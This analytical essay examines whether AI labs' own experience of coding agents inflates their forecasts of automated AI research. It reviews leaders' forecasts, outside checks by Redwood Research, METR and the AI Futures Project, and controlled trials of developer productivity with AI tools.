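# Does AI labs' experience of coding automation bias their forecasts and safety priorities?

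## The inference from coding to AI research, and what would make it biased

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development with little or no human labour. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), openly pursue it. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues. So far, the labs have automated only part of this work. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, now do most of the programming inside these companies. The people who see this every day also make influential forecasts of when AI research automation will arrive, and they write their companies' safety plans. They may infer too much from what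 they see, though people outside the labs may infer too little.

Much of the evidence comes from two organisations outside the AI labs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive.

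### Engineering and research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training runs, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers from research scientists in much the same way, but add that the two jobs overlap in practice.

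The overlap between coding and research matters because the same phrase can describe either. Toner and colleagues count "designing experiments" as scientists' work, close to forming hypotheses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a stage that includes writing and debugging code and collecting datasets. So a claim that AI now designs experiments could mean that it exercises scientific judgement or that it does a good deal of programming.

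Before 2025, engineers at Anthropic typically asked a chatbot for snippets of code and pasted them into an editor. Over the next year or so, agents began to edit whole files, then to run the code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Engineers moved towards directing and reviewing the agents' work, and by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

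Research has changed less evenly. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. This missing skill is usually called research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

### The chain of inference

The reasoning that leads from coding to safety plans has five steps:

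1. AI speeds up our coding.
2. So it speeds up our researchers.
3. So it speeds up AI progress.
4. So AI research automation is near.
5. So we should plan safety work around it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses lines of code, then researchers' output, then the prospect of AI systems building their own successors. It ends by arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development.

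Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up writing software. It is real only if the same work, at the same quality, takes less time from start to finish, including the time people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it, and checking and fixing its output. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code cannot show whether the uplift is real.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. It depends on how much of the job is coding and on how people use the hours they save. METR (2026) gives an example with two kinds of task, writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed code changes). A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who splits a ten-hour day evenly between the two finishes five documents and one pull request without AI, and five of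 each with it.

The old day's work now takes six hours instead of ten, a speedup of 1.7. The new day's work would once have taken thirty hours, a speedup of 3. METR also calculates the value uplift, which is the increase in the worth of the work rather than the time saved on each task. If value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, so that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, the value uplift is about 2.2. A fivefold coding uplift therefore slightly more than doubles useful output, but an engineer who judges by their current tasks will report a tripling.

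METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it quick. The ordering of the three figures also holds only if people know where AI helps them. Those who overestimate its help may spend their hours on the wrong tasks, and the mistake then reduces their output as well as making their estimate inaccurate.

The overall research speedup is the factor by which AI raises a lab's whole pace of AI progress. It depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and models also improve when labs train them with more of it. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already met one such limit, since people there cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating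 AI research right now*, estimates that a lab probably needs a researcher uplift of around ten for AI to double its overall pace of progress, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

Measuring how fast work goes today is not enough to support a forecast that AI research will soon be automated. Toner and colleagues describe several futures that all begin with automated coding, and watching agents write code does not show which one is under way. Automation may spread to every task and progress may compound. It may spread but progress may still peter out, because each round of improvement contributes too little to the next. It may stop at work that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes, and that work would then limit the pace of progress. Or people may keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

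Anthropic answers that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude handles this kind of loop well. It adds that each researcher can steer far more work than before even if Claude never acquires good taste, and that taste may be one more skill that AI systems lack for a time and then pick up, as they did with explaining jokes. The first two points are good reasons to expect faster research with people still in charge. Only the third supports a forecast of full automation, and it rests on early, narrow tests of Claude's judgement and on the analogy with other skills.

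The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading lab would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A lab could in principle reach that point while humans still choose its research directions.

**Safety plans.** The last step requires that timing changes which safety work is worth doing, and that the expected loss from preparing too early is smaller than from preparing too late. It does not require certainty about runaway automation. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about how likely it is, but broadly agreed that the possibility warrants preparation now. Safety plans already use estimates of speedup formally, through capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a lab has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In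 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The charge of bias is about how people reach the conclusion, which could be true even if a step in the inference fails. AI research automation could be close even if every engineer's estimate of personal speedup were wrong. Other evidence, such as a direct measurement of how fast a lab's models improve, can support a later step in the inference without relying on those estimates.

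### Three ways to go wrong in one direction

Bias is systematic error in one direction. Suppose AI has exactly doubled the output of a lab's researchers. If half of them guess that it has multiplied their output by 1.5 and half guess 2.5, their errors are random and the average is right. If nearly all of them guess 3 or 4, the average is too high, and asking more of them will not correct it. But a researcher who has spent a month with an unreleased model may give a much higher figure than any outsider would and be correct, because the researcher has evidence that outsiders lack. A gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates therefore does not prove that either group is biased. To test for bias, someone has to compare both groups' estimates with an outcome that neither group controls.

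Bias could first enter when people estimate how much AI speeds up their work. They have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, and the work itself has changed in the meantime. A randomized controlled trial, which assigns tasks to AI or no AI by chance, can expose errors in these estimates if participants also estimate their own gain. METR ran such a trial with software developers in 2025. Awareness of the problem seems to change people's answers. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported a smaller gain in the value of their work than any other subgroup, and suspected that the staff had past gaps between perceived and actual productivity in mind. This does not show that their figure is right. Trials can be biased too, but toward understating the speedup. When METR repeated its developer experiment, it found that selection among the participants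 had grown, mainly because developers now expected more from AI (METR, 2026). If the developers who expect the most from AI don't take part, the measured speedup will be too low.

Someone can judge their own coding uplift accurately and still make the separate mistake of extending it to unlike work. Toner and colleagues report a suspicion that the tasks AI has automated so far are systematically easier to delineate, describe and assess than the rest. Tests often show within minutes that a program is faulty, but evaluating a research idea may require a full training run. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AI research as a field where candidate solutions are easy to generate and hard to verify.

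Measuring research taste separately from coding ability would reveal this error. Such measurements were scarce until recently. Chan and colleagues observed in March 2026 that benchmarks mainly covered software engineering and largely left out the generation and ranking of ideas. *TasteVal* (2026) separates the two skills by having the model under test only propose experiments and interpret results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so being better at programming gives the model no advantage. The extension from coding to research was sound if scores on such tests rise along with coding ability, and unsound if they flatten while coding keeps improving rapidly.

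Selection effects may also bias the labs' forecasts. These are distortions that arise because the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those left out. People who expect rapid AI progress have more reason to join a frontier lab, and those with the most striking views have more reason to publish them. Daily work may also select which progress people see. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* offers the guess that people perceive more AI progress the more closely their days resemble an AI researcher's, since the industry has concentrated on automating engineering. A survey could check this. The AI Futures Project considered the selection problem in its spring forecast. It noted that some lab researchers whom its members respect expected automated AI research sooner than they did. It gave their view modest weight because many other researchers expected the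 milestone later. It still counted the view as evidence, because if nobody at the labs expected the milestone by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

To detect selection, someone would have to survey a random sample of lab staff, including those who rarely code, and ask comparable researchers elsewhere the same questions. Checking all their forecasts against what happened would then show whether the people heard most often are also the least accurate.

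### What insiders may know

The rival hypothesis is that lab staff expect more of AI because they have seen more of what it can do. Toner and colleagues found that frontier labs often use new models for their own research before releasing them. They say the labs' researchers have "front-row seats", but caution that impressions sometimes mislead. These researchers also know their models' weaknesses, so they can choose tasks that suit the models, and they build tools around their own work. An outsider could correctly measure a released model's effect on programmers at other companies and still learn little about what happens inside a lab.

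Publication delay adds to the difficulty. AI ability is often measured by time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a study published eight months after its data was collected describes systems with a quarter of the current time horizon. As long as AI keeps improving, such studies will always understate its current ability. By the definition above, outsiders who rely on them are therefore biased too.

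The best test so far came in November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR access to extensive non-public data. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. They are outsiders who had thought harder about the question than almost anyone, and evidence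 from inside a lab moved them sharply towards the labs' view.

The staff's own estimates also look less inflated in this light. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that people at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12, close to the figure of about 10 that a doubling of progress would imply. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the 10 comes from a simple model in which labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, and other reasonable assumptions would change it a lot.

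Outsiders also cannot fully check the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters who changed their minds were relying on METR's judgement of data they could not see, from a single company. The finding also bears mainly on whether AI is speeding up progress now. It does not settle whether the remaining work of choosing problems will be automated on a similar schedule, and lab staff could still be too confident about that.

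Changes in access can help tell the explanations apart. If private information accounts for the gap, the gap should narrow in the months after a lab releases a model its staff have been using, because outsiders then have the same model. Employees who share an internal model should also give similar forecasts whether they spend their days coding or planning experiments. If the forecasts instead rise with the hours a person spends directing coding agents, among colleagues who all have the same access, then private information does not explain the differences between them.

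## What lab leaders have concluded from their own coding experience

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly reasoned from coding automation to research automation. At Davos in January 2026, he said he had imagined labs reaching AI at the level of top human experts by making models that were good at coding and AI research, then using them to build the next generation faster. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he told the audience that his disagreement about dates with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and was on stage with him, "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Amodei has also made several dated forecasts about coding, which other people have checked.

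### From 90% of the code to the whole job

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast on 10 March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but did not say whose code he meant. He was more careful about the next stage, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, though he expected AI to take over those jobs eventually.

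The six months ended in September. In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams", but not uniformly. Much of the press missed this qualification, including the Daily Star in *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025).

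Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked the claim the same month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) and that the share reached 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, including those that people run once and discard, would bring the share closer to 90%. Redwood concluded that the prediction had failed and would probably take nine to fifteen months to come true. It also pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that AI was progressing fast and that he had been right. If that incentive shaped his claim, the overstatement may owe more to salesmanship than to any illusion from working with coding agents.

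Others disagreed about what would count as success for the forecast. An entry headed *Dario Amodei* on the forum LessWrong scored it "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that lines of code are not a relevant measure. A reader replied that lines were a fairly natural measure of the amount of code, and probably what Amodei had meant.

By late January 2026, the share of code written by AI had risen. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cherny put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson said 70–90%. The share was much lower elsewhere. Researchers reported in *Science* that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions they examined from US programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more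 than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. It calls this a conservative measure and says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code.

So the forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. For merged code at Anthropic, it was right about the direction but months too early. It was still a much better guide than assuming nothing of the kind would happen. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded in March 2026 that Amodei had mainly been too facile in making the twelve-month prediction, which had been saved in the expectation that it would prove laughable.

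Amodei's forecasts then shifted to a different target. At Davos he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. Soon afterwards he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that AI writing 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion". His scale runs from AI writing 90% of the lines to writing all of them, then doing 90% of an engineer's whole job (including testing features and writing memos), then all of today's job, and finally to a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. He had already listed much of the remaining human work in March 2025, so this was not simply a retreat. But success at the bottom of the scale is little help in predicting when AI will reach the top.

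The January forecast runs until January 2027, and whether it has come true so far depends heavily on whether it is read as "most" or "all" of the job. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could work out its own method for an underspecified engineering problem, which could be most of the job, but people still supplied the goal and reviewed code.

Amodei has given very different estimates of how much coding models help. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that he said in the Benioff conversation that teams were roughly ten times more productive. A few months later he told Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. A team's output can grow far more than a company's overall pace, but a gap this large is hard to explain by definitions alone. He used the lower figure when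 discussing AI progress, so he was not simply inferring research speed from the share of code written by AI. He expected the speedup to keep growing, and METR's November assessment suggests that it did.

Patel also raised METR's 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower. Amodei replied that at Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous", because commercial pressure left no time for feeling productive without being productive. But such pressure doesn't stop people from misjudging their own speed. His better answer was that Anthropic sees the results every few months when it launches a model. Patel objected that the labs kept overtaking one another, which is odd if the best coding model gives its owner a large advantage. Amodei answered that the advantage had until recently been too small to notice, and that competitors were using Anthropic's models too.

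### The date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025, in recommendations to the White House science office, Anthropic also said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term covers systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, points out that the wording varied. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect", its formal submission said such systems "could emerge as soon as" those dates, and Amodei's original essay allowed that they might take much longer.

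Experience of automated coding cannot have produced this forecast, because the forecast came first. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70–80% confident of Nobel-level AI within two to four years. He argued that models had improved steadily since 2019 as labs trained them with more computing power and data, and he expected the trend to continue. He later told Patel that he might not have predicted that coding in particular would advance so fast.

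Amodei later cited coding as a reason to expect even faster progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he first extrapolated the general trend, then argued that this probably underestimated the pace, because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next models. He inferred from this that AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation builds the next by itself. If coding experience has biased Amodei, it has probably made him more confident in a belief he already held.

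Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to make Anthropic's official forecast testable. The milestones below are Redwood's reconstruction of what would have to happen first.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering work AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks of about an hour and a half |
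| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not comparable | All or virtually all research engineering |

Full automation of AI research would follow in February 2027. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. Its main reason was that METR's time-horizon trend pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. It also doubted that powerful AI would come soon after automated engineering, and thought the gap might be one to four years. Even if everything in the June row came true, Redwood would raise its estimate only to about 15%.

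Progress has beaten Redwood's expectations but has probably fallen short of the table. By June 2026, Anthropic could cite METR's finding that its Claude Mythos Preview model managed tasks of at least 16 hours, a level Redwood had expected about six months later. METR could not measure much beyond 16 hours. Redwood roughly estimated performance on a lab's internal engineering tasks by halving METR's figure, which gives at least one working day and matches the March row. In September, OpenAI said its systems could handle research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. That is well short of many months, although the company and the kind of task are different.

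Redwood proposed to count the forecast as false if AI clearly could not automate AI research by the start of July 2027, so the forecast is still unresolved. Amodei's date has since moved. When Patel pressed him in early 2026, he said he had a fifty-fifty hunch that powerful AI would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three, and gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028.

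The June essay mentions AI-written code, but it relies mainly on those scaling laws and on similar gains in fields such as biology, physics and law. Amodei also told Patel that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks, was now showing the same steady returns as earlier kinds of training. This evidence does not depend on how productive Anthropic's engineers feel, but it is still partly tied to coding, because many standard measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon, rely heavily on software tasks.

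### The argument of *When AI builds itself*

Anthropic published its fullest statement of the case in June 2026. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, had confirmed the company's powerful-AI forecast in September 2025. Its premise is that AI progress is mostly incremental. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. Between them, it says, progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets results.

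This account of the past is plausible, but it supports the case for automation less than it seems to. One of those resources is computing power, and writing code faster does not create more of it. Incremental work also requires somebody to judge what to scale up next and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

The next premise is that AI is already taking over the incremental work, and Anthropic has the most evidence for it. Claude writes most of the company's code and has become very good at improving a program against a fixed score. But Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

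The third premise, that research judgement may follow, has much weaker support. Anthropic tested whether Claude could suggest a better next step than its researchers, but mainly at moments chosen because the researcher had taken a detour. When the researcher had already chosen well, Claude seldom did better. The analogy with explaining jokes is also weak, because a reader can judge an explanation in seconds, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

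Anthropic's conclusion is milder than many summaries suggest. The company describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems design their own successors. It thinks the evidence points to the second. It calls the third plausible but gives no date for it, which makes the company's document more cautious than the essay its chief executive had published five months earlier.

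Anthropic describes several ways progress could stall. The exponential curves it has measured may turn out to be S-curves that flatten. More data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case the field would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. Chips or electricity could run short. Anthropic includes the possibility of a stall "for completeness" but thinks it unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. That is a weak reason, since an S-curve looks exponential until it starts to bend.

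The caveat about bottlenecks damages the argument more. Besides the bottleneck in code review, Anthropic's staff have begun to generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. When ideas are plentiful, choosing among them becomes a larger part of the work. So the more successfully labs automate coding, the more the forecast depends on the premise about judgement.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

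OpenAI stated its March 2028 goal in a livestream in autumn 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said in the livestream that the company expected to have AI capable of intern-level research by September 2026. He described both as internal planning goals and said the dates might be quite wrong. Redwood Research found it unclear to what extent the goals were predictions or ambitions.

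On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its earlier goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

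OpenAI used its own measurements to assess its own goal, and its definition of an intern is lenient. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with working "under human direction", but it shows how far such an intern is from a researcher. High-level planning, which would have to change most by 2028, made up a minimal share of what agents produced.

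OpenAI is also more cautious than Amodei about what coding shows. It says the amount of code its researchers write is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for agent use. Its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI still concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", and cites its staff's impressions alongside the data.

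Pachocki sounded surer in an essay published at the same time. In a passage that Kahn quotes, he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research "is not 'getting there'" but keeping people involved in the process. So he saw the main open question as how to automate research safely.

### Where Google DeepMind differs

At Davos, Hassabis said that all the labs were working on a self-improvement loop, and that he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. He doubted that success there would carry over to everything else, because testing a prediction in physics or chemistry may take a slow experiment, and coming up with the right question is much harder than answering it. He thought one or two ingredients might still be missing, and that closing the loop in some domains might require human-level general AI first.

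Anthropic makes the inference openly, most strongly in Amodei's own essays. OpenAI makes it with hedges and has built a schedule around it. Hassabis does not make it. In January he called the past year's progress remarkable but kept his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that AI will have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. If self-improvement alone did not achieve this, he expected labs to need other advances, such as models that go on learning after training.

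The disagreement is some evidence that watching agents write code does not by itself make people expect automated research soon. Hassabis had also watched coding improve, and it did not shorten his forecast. But Google DeepMind's engineers may have relied on agents less than Anthropic's did at the time, and neither man's statements show how much his experience at work influenced his forecast.

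## Controlled trials of software developers

Patel was citing a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 when he challenged Amodei about developers who felt faster with AI but were slower. The developers' misjudgement is still the best direct evidence that skilled people can be wrong about how much AI helps them. The slowdown, however, occurred with tools that are now long out of date.

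### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

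The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. If the coin flip permitted AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any revisions after code review. Earlier experiments had often counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise without productivity gains if developers write wordier code or split one job into several. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin flip.

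| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But the data are very hard to reconcile with the kind of speedup everyone expected.

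At the measured rate, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. Yet the developers believed AI had saved them a fifth of the time, which implies they thought the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. They went wrong in comparing work done with AI to work done without it.

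The machine learning experts included people from frontier labs. Becker and colleagues gave all the experts detailed information about the study and offered them more money for more accurate forecasts. The experts still overestimated the benefit by more than the developers did, and the machine learning experts were not visibly more accurate than the economists.

When they could use AI, developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take. A manager who counted lines would have recorded a large gain, even though the work took longer.

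### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could help them only a little. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was unwritten. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

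In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Waiting for the AI took only about 4% of their time, while reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9%.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues still listed lack of practice among ten possible causes for which the evidence was mixed or missing. They found evidence against the other six, including cheating and the use of outdated models. The study had only 16 developers, so its comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

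One participant, the sole active maintainer of a project that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript, later published an account of doing nine tasks with AI and ten without. The AI kept breaking the project's conventions, even though neighbouring folders contained many examples to follow. After the maintainer had refined the prompt at length, the AI would write three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong. The maintainer had come to treat making it do all the work as a kind of game, and found this more fun than typing out similar tests but probably no faster. Another participant admitted to opening social media while the AI worked and staying there long after it had finished.

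These accounts suggest that people may mistake easier or more enjoyable work for faster work. Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence that developers were giving up speed for ease, though some said that working with AI took less effort. The gap made METR's researchers more pessimistic about using simple employee surveys to monitor how much AI was speeding up research inside the labs.

### The second trial

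METR began another trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By then, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's effect on productivity.

METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than it estimated.

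Recruitment was the first problem, because participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI and a growing share of developers were unwilling to. One said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the sample.

Developers who did take part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

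A made-up example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40, which reduces the total from 1,000 minutes to 730, a saving of 27%. But the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial. On the seven that remain, AI reduces the total from 700 minutes to 610, a saving of only 13%. The coin flip is fair and 13% is correct for the tasks in the trial, but it is less than half the saving across all ten tasks.

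If a colleague also has ten tasks, each of which AI cuts from 100 minutes to 40, but refuses to take part, the true saving for the two developers is almost 44%, while the trial's estimate is still 13%.

Lower pay probably made the selection bias worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers were paid less for the inconvenience. METR thinks refusals rose mainly because developers expected more from AI, but the pay cut means the rise cannot be taken purely as a sign of better tools.

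The time records were also less trustworthy. Some developers did something else while an agent worked on a task, then struggled to say how long the task had taken. AI looks slower if developers count all the waiting than if they count only the minutes spent giving instructions. Other developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were most tedious by hand, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was.

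METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and the highest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD then made assumptions that deliberately favoured a high figure: that half the relevant work was missing, and that the missing work resembled the most favourable cases in the data. Under these assumptions, the speedup was about 20%.

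That calculation fails if the missing tasks are unlike anything in the trial. If AI saves no time on nine two-hour tasks but cuts another task from 20 hours to two, the total falls from 38 hours to 20, and the whole saving comes from a task that a developer might have held back. But the 20 hours is a developer's guess about how long the work would take without AI, which is the kind of guess that proved wrong in the first trial. Refusing to work without AI shows that people expect a large benefit, but not that they would get one. METR's second trial therefore cannot establish whether AI greatly speeds up developers or they only believe it does, though its estimates did move in the direction of a real speedup.

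Selection may have affected the first trial too. One participant later described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and large open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more. The 19% figure may therefore somewhat overstate the slowdown, even for the tools of early 2025.

### Earlier trials at companies

Most earlier experiments had found gains. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, built a simple web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues objected that the task was unlike most software work and probably close to examples in the AI's training data.

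Cui and colleagues ran a much larger set of field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. Access increased the number of pull requests per week by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

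These results and METR's slowdown can both be right. The researchers at the companies counted what developers completed in their ordinary jobs, while METR timed experts on predefined tasks in code they knew well. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that much of the disagreement arises because AI's gains on new projects shrink or reverse on mature ones. They found no study designed to test this. METR's second trial is weak evidence against it. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including newer and smaller ones, and had the smaller estimated speedup, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

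Other randomized experiments in workplaces have also had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites some that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant rise. Such results are hard to combine because studies use different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes across the research, and a typical study used about five.

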